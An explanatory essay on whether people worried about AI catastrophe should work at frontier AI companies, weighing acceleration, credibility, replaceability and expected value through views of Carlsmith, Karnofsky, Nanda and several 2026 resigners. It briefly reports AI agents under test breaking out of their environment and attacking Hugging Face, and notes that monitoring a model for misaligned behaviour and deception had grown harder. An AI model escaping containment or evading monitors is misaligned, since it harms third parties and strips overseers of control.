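# Careers in the AI industry for people who want to reduce AI risk: weighing the harm against the expected benefit

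## The career choice and the ideas needed to judge it

Some people who work for companies building advanced AI think it could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They hope to make the technology safer from within, or to learn things they can use elsewhere. Critics reply that the same jobs speed up the technology's development and make a dangerous business look respectable. The debate is mostly about frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. It is partly about facts, such as how much difference one employee makes, and partly about ethics and how to decide when nobody can be sure whether an action helps or hurts.

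### One engineer, three offers

A machine-learning engineer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% would not be unusual in the industry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Rob Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that phrase may cover outcomes less severe than extinction or loss of control.

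The engineer has three job offers. Two are from the same frontier company, one on the team that trains its next model and one on its safety team. The third is from a non-profit evaluator, an outside group such as METR or Apollo Research that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The training job is capabilities work, which means its main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. It could still do some good indirectly. The engineer would learn how people build frontier models and could give away part of a large salary. And if the company is more careful than its rivals, its success may give careful people more say over the technology. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, an Anthropic employee who does capabilities work called it "probably good on net" because Anthropic in particular ought to have more influence, though the employee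 counted speeding up AI development as a harm. The employee would probably quit if many staff at other labs felt and reasoned the same way, but did not believe that they did.

On the safety team, the engineer would do work meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact careers, lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and stronger collaborators as advantages of doing this work inside a company. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, added that a safety technique helps little until somebody works through all the details of putting it into the product, which company staff are in a position to do.

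The evaluator can offer the engineer less access, since it depends on what companies agree to show it. But the engineer would be more independent there, because an evaluator's staff can look for problems with a model without their salaries depending on its sales. 80,000 Hours counts such groups among the alternatives that generally have fewer of the downsides.

The main objection to company jobs is acceleration, which means bringing forward the date of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) and so leaving less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies have this effect, including fundraising and sales, because whatever makes the company more successful helps it build faster. A gain at one company may also push its rivals to hurry and cut corners, a pressure known as race dynamics.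 The training team's work is the clearest example of acceleration, because bigger models with more data and computing power have driven much of the recent progress. The safety team can also contribute, because a model that reliably does what people ask is more useful, so more people adopt it and build on it.

Contributing directly to a dangerous system is a different harm from speeding up its development. Even if the company would have finished its model on the same day without the engineer, the engineer's code could still be in the model that causes the catastrophe, and many people would think that mattered. A safety researcher might be in the same position if the company released the model because of the researcher's partial fix.

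Employees also lend their company credibility. When someone known to worry about AI risk joins a company, outsiders may come to trust it more than the new employee does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, discussed this problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He published his reservations partly so that readers could tell how far his move was an endorsement, and he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) than the typical person at Anthropic. Most engineers will never publish their reservations this way. The safety team probably lends the company more credibility than the training team does, and an outside evaluator's report that finds no problems may lend even more.

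Finally, the job may damage the judgement of the person who takes it. 80,000 Hours warns that an employee may come to take the risks less seriously for social reasons, without having heard a good argument, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Todd also distrusts the reasoning that leads people to take such jobs, because he finds it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well.

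### Terms for comparing the offers

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. If the engineer would finish a training run ten days early, and the runner-up for the job would have finished it eight days early, the engineer's counterfactual effect on the schedule is two days. The comparison also includes what the engineer would have done instead. A useful year on the safety team is a poor choice if a year at the evaluator would have been more useful. Carlsmith attributed much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic to this opportunity cost.

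*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work had the person declined it. It is high in the example, because the runner-up would have supplied eight of the ten days. 80,000 Hours does not find it very convincing when people excuse a harmful job on the grounds that somebody will do it anyway. An offer is a reason to think that the engineer would do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case one more worker means more work done. Replaceability also reduces the benefit of taking a good job. If an equally able runner-up is waiting for the safety job, the engineer adds little by taking it, though 80,000 Hours reports that such jobs can be very hard to fill.

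*Career capital* is the skills, contacts, reputation and money that raise a person's later impact. For example, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. The same experience can also count against a candidate, because governments and evaluators that value independence may hesitate to hire someone who still owns a stake in an AI company.

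*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the safety job has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by two in a million, and a 40% chance of raising it by one in a million. The expected reduction, in millionths, is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

and the job looks worth taking. Now let the possible benefit be one in a million and the possible harm two:

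0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

The odds still favour a good result, yet the job does harm in expectation.

*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether the overall effect of an action is good or bad. An engineer who cannot tell which of those two sums is closer to the truth faces sign uncertainty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a real example. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. It has helped developers control their models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field by making the models much more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk on balance, but concedes that specialists disagree about which research does. People can still form a best guess under sign uncertainty. Carlsmith, for example, judged Anthropic net positive in expectation but admitted he was less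 sure of this than he would like.

### Where the debate came from

This way of judging jobs owes much to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. 80,000 Hours grew out of that movement in Oxford in 2011 and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. It asked graduates to compare careers by their effects on the world, and it came to rank AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. Readers who accepted both the method and the ranking naturally asked whether they should work at the organizations building AI.

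By then some people with the same worry had started their own companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, a co-founder and its chief executive, has written that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic the next year, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. 80,000 Hours says that seven OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, and links their departure to differences over safety. So the founders of two of the leading companies had faced a version of the engineer's dilemma before the offers were made, and had decided to build AI.

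80,000 Hours published its review of frontier company jobs in June 2023 and substantially rewrote it in August 2024. Arden Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events in between had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, who was back in charge within days, and several senior safety staff had resigned from the company. Small changes in wording reflect this concern. In the 2023 summary, which it also posted as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, and listed a chance to shape the lab's approach to governance among the advantages. In the rewritten summary, it changed "many roles" to "some roles". In the new text, it also advises readers against making influence over a company's culture or decisions a big reason for joining, and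 gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

### Why the question sharpened in 2026

The models became more capable, and some became harder to supervise. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, highlighted concerns that monitoring it for misaligned behaviour had become harder. AI systems had also begun to do part of the research that goes into their successors. Carried far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, and Amodei wrote that September that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". This matters for careers because work that speeds up today's model may also speed up the next one, and because employees may lose their bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. 80,000 Hours now tells frontier company staff that their influence "may disappear soon".

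In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the height of the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis that drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13.

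An engineer considering the evaluator's offer could read that analysis as encouragement or as a warning. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. By then, people were openly debating whether to leave or stay. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, told AI workers that they might be asking whether they should leave too, and urged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage.

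### Three views, and what divides them

People who favour working inside AI companies argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not people worried about its risks help build it, so some of those people should work where the safety research and decisions happen. People who favour staying out hold that employees who think their company is recklessly building potentially world-ending technology should quit immediately and explain their concerns to the world's media and governments, as *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) puts it. Others, including 80,000 Hours, would judge each job separately because they think the answer depends on the role, the company and the person.

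Todd thinks much of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and who see little hope in safety research, want an indefinite pause and regard company jobs as useless for that purpose or worse. Those who think that nobody can stop AI, and that humanity will probably get through, are much keener on the jobs. The likelihood of catastrophe surely matters, but it cannot settle the engineer's case alone. Hubinger's figure is higher than the engineer's, and he made it public while working at Anthropic. The choice depends at least as much on whether safety research can succeed in the time available, and on whether capability restraint, which means slowing or halting AI development by agreement or by law, is achievable. Even people who want restraint disagree about where to work for it. Some expect companies to resist any limit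 on themselves and would rather push from outside. Carlsmith replies that companies are well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation, and that their staff can help with both.

Other disagreements are about the effects of these jobs, including how much one worker speeds up AI, whether faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, and whether employees change what their companies do or are themselves changed by pay, colleagues and contracts. Someone who had answered all of these questions would still have to decide how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit against a tiny chance of an enormous harm, with poor estimates of both.

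The moral disagreement could remain even after all of that is settled. Carlsmith thinks a person can rightly do safety work even at an institution that does more harm than good, if their own contribution is good. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a position he named SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which he takes to require worried employees to quit whether they work on capabilities or safety. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply to him, calls building a thing that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, regardless of its results. An engineer who believes that about the training job will think it wrong even if its expected value is positive.

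## The case for working inside AI companies

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which made him more pessimistic. The plan can succeed if developers get lucky and controlling superintelligence takes no great scientific advance. Otherwise, they must get weaker AI systems to do the missing research very quickly, although people will struggle to check the results and some of those systems may be working against them.

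A person can hold these beliefs and still take the job, because the case for working inside does not require AI companies to be safe. It rests on four claims:

- Powerful AI will probably arrive whether or not worried people help to build it.
- A comparatively careful company at the frontier can do good that its rivals will not.
- Some protective work needs access to frontier models and to the people who make decisions about them.
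- Few people are both able and willing to do that work.

The claims about what would happen anyway and about careful companies mostly support the existence of a company such as Anthropic. The claims about access and scarce people support taking a particular job, and could be true even at a company the world would be better without.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

Carlsmith does not think that medical advances or economic growth justify the present risk of building superintelligence. He thinks even selfish people would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he adds that people can misuse this argument when they just want to be "part of the action".

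Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, makes the claim more forcefully in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is not neutral, as he acknowledges, because he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

Karnofsky rejects the common picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks too many developers have no wish to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer that all of them slowed down, but each does better for itself by speeding up, whatever the others do. A company that races is then part of the problem, like a person who litters because everyone else does. Karnofsky accepts this reasoning for littering. But some AI developers do not believe in the danger, and others may accept it for a chance at enormous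 success. He expects that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire.

He also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow a little, mainly because fewer people would be doing capabilities work. He would welcome the delay, but he thinks the withdrawal would make things worse overall.

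One objection is that worried people helped to create the race they now call inevitable. Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the main contenders in 2019 were OpenAI and DeepMind, that Anthropic joined them in 2021, and that the leaders of all three were unusually worried about AI. If one had held back, the others might have been more willing to do the same. Karnofsky replied that withdrawing ten years ago would have slowed AI more than withdrawing now, though still only moderately, and that the extra time would have been worth less because people weren't doing much with the time they had. His reply addresses what to do now better than it answers the objection about the past.

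Wiblin also suggested that the leaders of rival companies might be more worried than they admit. Karnofsky said he would be astonished if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China secretly wanted to slow down. This is one well-connected person's impression from mid-2025. If he were wrong, or if those people changed their minds, it would matter a great deal, because companies that all wanted to slow down could agree to do so together.

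Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion using decision theory. Under some versions, people should choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. He argues that even then, Anthropic's decision to stop would not lead a developer who intends to continue regardless to stop too. He can therefore think both that a wiser world would let no company build superintelligence yet and that Anthropic should not shut down alone.

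He expects that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky, stressing that he was not speaking for Anthropic, said that if he ran such a company, he would stop when an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask whether a public halt would move governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. A company that follows this rule and expects to be ignored will keep building for as long as the signs are unclear, which may be most of the time that matters.

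### What a careful company can add

If AI is coming anyway, it may still matter who builds it. Carlsmith lists several things that frontier companies are well placed to do, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Such a company can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and show the public what it finds. It can share its safety research, set an example for the industry and argue for regulation or even pauses. At the right time, it could also put a great deal of AI labour into safety research. These benefits are the main reason he tentatively concludes that Anthropic does more good than harm.

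Karnofsky explains how the benefits might spread to other companies. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that makes it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The first company to build a safeguard like this has to get it working and then make it inexpensive to run, after which rivals can adopt it easily. A careful company may also attract talented people who want a responsible employer, which pushes rivals to become more responsible to compete for them. And a company with popular models learns how people use them and how the models behave in real use. It can publish what it learns even if no rival changes anything.

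Karnofsky compares this approach with a campaign in which Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity, and he guessed that they had kept at least half of the pledges. He thinks AI companies could also make many cheap improvements if somebody worked out the details. However, the comparison supports cheap measures better than it supports taking jobs at AI companies, since the egg campaigners pressured companies from outside.

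Competition may prevent a careful company from doing any of this. Wiblin asked how Anthropic could keep up with its rivals while paying a "safety tax", the cost of precautions that they skip. Karnofsky answered that the precautions partly offset their own cost, because many of Anthropic's best people are there to do safety work. He also thinks research can bring the cost down, as it did for solar power. But when Wiblin suggested that the company might end up spending nearly everything on keeping up, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". Carlsmith is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things at a serious cost to its business. The case for a careful company is therefore much stronger if it relies on the company to publish research than if it relies on the company to support a pause that would stop its own next model.

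Wiblin said that many people felt let down by OpenAI, which he roughly estimated had kept about 40% of its early promises. Karnofsky advised against basing trust in a company on any single promise or governance arrangement. He would judge a company by many of its decisions and compare it with its competitors. He said people who cannot make that judgement can do good safety work without trusting any AI company. Carlsmith finds Anthropic's record mixed. There is some evidence that early investors thought it had committed to not pushing the frontier. It took costly steps to hold back but later changed course.

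### The world without Anthropic

Carlsmith also imagines the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the world without it. In that world, the other frontier companies would still be racing, but without a competitor that puts some pressure on them to be careful.

But the result of the thought experiment depends on what happens to Anthropic's staff, as Carlsmith points out in a footnote. If they disappear along with the company, the world loses a great deal of safety research. If the safety researchers work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, non-profits and government agencies instead, much of that research would still happen, and some of it may do more good there. Some of the capabilities staff would speed up Anthropic's rivals, while others might not work on AI at all. Carlsmith counts the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic among the arguments that the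 company may be doing net harm, and warns that it could make the thought experiment misleading.

The effect of losing a company also depends on when we imagine it disappearing. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its investors, its customers and many of its staff would probably move to rivals that have already learned from its work. If nobody had founded it in 2021, the AI race might have gone differently. So someone could regret that it was founded and still not want it to close now. The engineer with three job offers has to find out whether Anthropic needs one more employee, which can't be inferred from either scenario.

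### Work that needs access

Comments from Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what goes on inside AI models, support Todd's point that somebody has to work a safety technique into the product. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the people who decide whether a frontier model will use a safety technique want it to solve a problem they care about without making the model worse, costing too much to run or taking too much engineering.

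Researchers outside AI companies often overlook some of what makes a safety technique usable in practice. A monitor for criminal requests is of little use if it keeps going off during ordinary conversations, and Nanda says that papers often fail to check for this. He also imagined finding the concept of being ethical inside Gemini, Google's model, and strengthening it. This would take very little extra computation, but the researchers would have to change code that many other teams use, and those teams might well resist. Employees know what their colleagues will ask, can run tests on the real model and can write the code themselves.

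Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, thinks his team now lacks people who can do this. According to Wiblin, Shah says the bottleneck has moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures adopted in a complicated organisation.

Good ideas can still come from outside the companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has suggested that many researchers have more freedom there. Shah counts Redwood Research's work on AI control, which includes a distinction between trusted and untrusted models, among the most useful outside research so far. Nanda agrees that Redwood and METR do excellent work, and attributes some of their success to talking with company staff throughout their projects. He thinks outsiders should aim to convince a company's safety team, who can then gather the evidence that their colleagues want. So the engineer could influence a frontier company while working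 at the evaluator, but probably only if someone at the company is willing to listen.

Another objection is that companies will do useful safety work even without worried employees, because unreliable models are hard to sell. Nanda used to think something similar. He assumed that any project that would make money was already under way and that no other project would be allowed. He now considers this badly wrong, because companies generally employ nobody to look across the whole business for work that others have missed. When a problem becomes urgent, the standard fix is to train the model on more examples of the right behaviour. Nanda does not think this would work for deception, presumably because a deceptive model could learn to behave well only on those examples. A safety team can prepare other tools before a launch depends on them, such as a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes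 out before it answers.

The reply raises the worry about acceleration again, because Nanda expects good safety work to also make models more useful. He would ask whether the work advances safety more than it advances general capabilities, and he admits that this can be hard to judge.

### Ten people at a careless company

If few people can do this work, and fewer want to, those who do may matter most at companies that have hardly any of them. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that is in a hurry and does not take the danger of misaligned AI seriously, but has ten employees who do. They have little influence over the company's strategy and few resources, but the company may let them do their work as long as they don't get in anyone's way.

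Shlegeris argues that even such a small group could reduce the risk substantially if it chose its projects well. The group could gather evidence of dangerous behaviour, install safeguards and do alignment research. Its measures would have to be cheap, use little computing power and demand hardly anything of colleagues, or the company would reverse them. He therefore wants researchers elsewhere to start developing techniques that such a group could use. His argument holds even if the company never becomes careful, as long as a few crude safeguards are much better than none.

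However, nearly all useful safeguards make demands on colleagues. Even a technically small measure can become a nuisance to other teams, as in Nanda's example of changing shared code. Ten safety researchers out of a thousand researchers could hardly expect much more than 1% of the computing power, and a company that thinks little of their work might give them less. It would also have a motive to stop them publishing frightening results. The ten would do better with measures that need not slow anyone down, such as reviewing records of what the company's own AI agents have done. Even then, ten safety researchers picked at random might achieve very little, because the plan requires people who are good at getting things done in an organisation.

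Nanda wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but he thinks only certain people should join the less careful ones. They should know how to get things done in an organisation, spot opportunities and act on them, be comfortable working with people they disagree with on important matters, and think independently. Nanda finds it takes active effort to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and he says anyone who is no better at this than he is should probably stay away from those companies.

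The argument from scarcity also weakens the case for joining Anthropic, which already has many safety researchers. Another one probably adds less there than at a company with ten, and each one who joins is unavailable to other organisations. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously, and mentions the danger of groupthink as well as the loss to other organisations. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place for him to do the particular work he wanted to do.

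### Defending a job without defending the company

Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic does net good is not decisive for his choice. He accepts that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But the employee's own work can have the opposite effect, and sometimes a larger one. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a company raises the chance of catastrophe by 100 in a million. A safety researcher there adds 0.1 in a million by making the company a little stronger, and removes 0.5 in a million through the research. Taking the job lowers the risk by 0.4 in a million, even though the company as a whole raises it.

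His evidence is mostly his own judgement of people he knows. He believes some of them are doing good, and acting rightly, at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He believes Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic, are also doing good and acting rightly. He concedes that each case must be examined separately, with some correction for bias, and he mostly leaves open when such work is morally permissible.

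The engineer's training job is harder to defend in this way, because its value depends almost entirely on whether a stronger company is good for the world. The safety job can still be worth doing even if one has a much lower opinion of the company.

Carlsmith also had to defend his own job on its merits. He was hired to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave. He acknowledged the serious objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such instructions, so better instructions will not help much. He replied that an obedient system could also do terrible harm if its instructions were flawed, as King Midas's wish was, and that the content of the instructions may affect how well developers can get a model to follow them. The instructions could also matter if people tried to use AI to seize power. He thought his background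 suited him to the task, and he expected to learn a great deal from seeing frontier AI development in practice.

The other two insiders are less favourable to company jobs in general than their own careers might suggest. Nanda thinks that joining a frontier company simply because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. One such plan is to become a technical adviser whom senior decision-makers trust, which means saying when fears are exaggerated as well as raising real ones. He says most of the people who improve safety at Google DeepMind do less visible work, producing the research and working code that a few senior colleagues need to argue for a safer choice.

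Karnofsky says that not everyone who wants to work on AI safety should go to Anthropic. Part of his own reason for being there does not apply to other people, because non-profits can offer neutrality, but his marriage meant that nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. He advises most people to look through the organisations that are hiring and choose one whose work and people they like, perhaps leaning a little towards non-profits because companies have so many of the openings. Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wished, but he thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work somewhere else.

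## The case for staying out or leaving

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He later wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic soon after Benton did (Hindustan Times, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*). Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, quit at about the same time and gave his reasons in an open letter that November.

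Some people who argue against working at frontier companies think nobody who fears a catastrophe should take any job there. Others think the companies do more harm than good, or that worried people are more useful elsewhere, but accept that a few jobs may be exceptions.

### What one more employee adds

A company decides how to use its employees' work. If it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe, a talented recruit helps it get there sooner, whatever the recruit hoped to achieve. Carlsmith makes an exception for people whose own work does enough good to outweigh this harm, but those who favour staying out think few jobs, if any, qualify.

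One reason to stay out or leave is that capabilities work and safety work go into the same product, and a company needs both to sell it. Will DePue, a former colleague of Coxon's at OpenAI, said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that somebody else then trained it to behave in the real world.

Another reason is that the safety research may not succeed in time. The hypothetical safety researcher in the previous section added 0.1 in a million to the risk of catastrophe by strengthening the company and removed 0.5 in a million through research. If the research has only a one in ten chance of producing anything usable before the company builds superintelligence, the expected benefit falls to 0.05 in a million, and on balance the job makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

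Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the best-known pessimists on this point. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the first company to build superintelligence is careful, so wanting careful people in front is not a reason to join one. Some safety research could still be useful, since better methods might change the outcome, but their premise suggests that researchers need much more time than they will have in a race.

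### Coxon's resignation

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. A friend tried to persuade him to move to other work, arguing that pretraining could be dangerous for the world. Coxon stayed in pretraining. He worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary.

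Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He continued to work on pretraining there until a week before he resigned, when he switched to safety research. He announced his resignation on September 8.

Reports differ on how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. The headline of Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, puts him there for three years, but the story itself divides that time between Anthropic and OpenAI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, replying to Coxon, thought he had been "six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon's own account is the best guide. He told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that he had spent four months at Anthropic, two months too few for any of his shares to vest. Most of his three years in the industry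 were therefore at OpenAI, and he had much less time to get to know the company he was resigning from.

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and they therefore had to build the technology themselves. He called accepting this race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

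Coxon argues that a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better option exists before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry while racing. He thinks better options may exist. He believed that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies to slow down more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models. This part of his argument doesn't require him to show that Anthropic's plan will fail, only that the people carrying it out have not ruled out the alternatives. He also objects to a private company making the decision at all, even if it has judged the odds correctly.

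Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say in private. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of anything the companies have hidden.

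### How a responsible competitor can feed the race

Starting a more careful company can speed up the AI race, even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose some researchers distrust the leading AI company and start a more careful one. The leader now has another rival, so it hurries. The researchers take this as proof that they were right to distrust it, and they hurry too.

Zarkesh (2026), the author of *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do research on training models to use computers. He still believes that the company began with a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he thinks that if employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and so does a compromise on safety that keeps it ahead. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before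 Anthropic would risk falling behind.

Zarkesh points to changes in Anthropic's strategy as evidence. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. It decided to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store customers' data, but later reversed that decision, and Zarkesh blames the reversal on competition. Anthropic might have had good reasons for any one of these changes, but they all go in the direction competition would push it.

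Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making the risks of AI much better known. More recently, it has let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next big pretraining run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety. These recent steps count against a simple version of his argument, because Anthropic risked falling behind by delaying the run.

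He still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it has helped Chinese developers, who can train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). He does not estimate how large any of these effects is, so his letter cannot show that they outweigh the good he credits the company with.

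Zarkesh's more original worry is about cooperation. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it does not trust others to lead. Thinking better of its rivals would weaken that justification, so it has a motive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh says he did not fully see his own motivated reasoning until he left.

Zarkesh gives the example of OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so give rivals an idea of how OpenAI's pretraining is going. Frontier companies guard this information closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" and hopes that the companies can use such figures to agree on a pace. He admits that a limit based on them might suit OpenAI commercially. Such a limit would also be a very rough guide to danger, because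 later training and safety filters change how much harm a model can do.

But every limit has flaws, and he fears that a company that distrusts its rivals will always find a reasonable objection to the one proposed. This is hard to test, because a company with good reason for distrust would raise the same objections. Anthropic rejecting every limit that put it at a disadvantage would be stronger evidence for his concern.

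The letter also bears on Karnofsky's hope that rivals will copy a careful company. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's example will have little effect on competitors without trust and cooperation. This view seems too pessimistic about cheap safeguards, which a company can copy even from a rival it dislikes. It is more convincing about slowing down, because a company that slows down has to rely on the others to do the same.

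Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better if its staff question some of the beliefs that got it there. He does not conclude that it should close. An engineer who can hold on to an unpopular view could reasonably take his letter as a reason to join and argue with colleagues.

### The trust that safety staff lend

Outsiders can't inspect most of what happens inside an AI company, so they judge it partly by who works there. A well-known safety team suggests that experts have the danger under control. If those experts have no plan for superintelligence, people trust the company more than they should. Politicians may see less need to regulate it, and engineers may be more comfortable joining.

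Coxon's career is a small example of the effect on engineers. He chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety, then spent nearly all his time there on pretraining. Karnofsky argues that a careful company's appeal to talented people pushes its rivals to be more responsible, but in Coxon's case that appeal brought the company another capabilities researcher.

At a Stanford event on November 9, Coxon said that frontier companies want to go as fast as possible and pay "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees don't leave en masse (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If that is true, the companies are falsely reassuring their employees, including safety-minded ones, who in turn reassure other people by staying. But this is Coxon's view of the companies' motives, and he offered little evidence for it. It also fits poorly with the delayed pretraining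 run and the reassigned researchers that Zarkesh describes.

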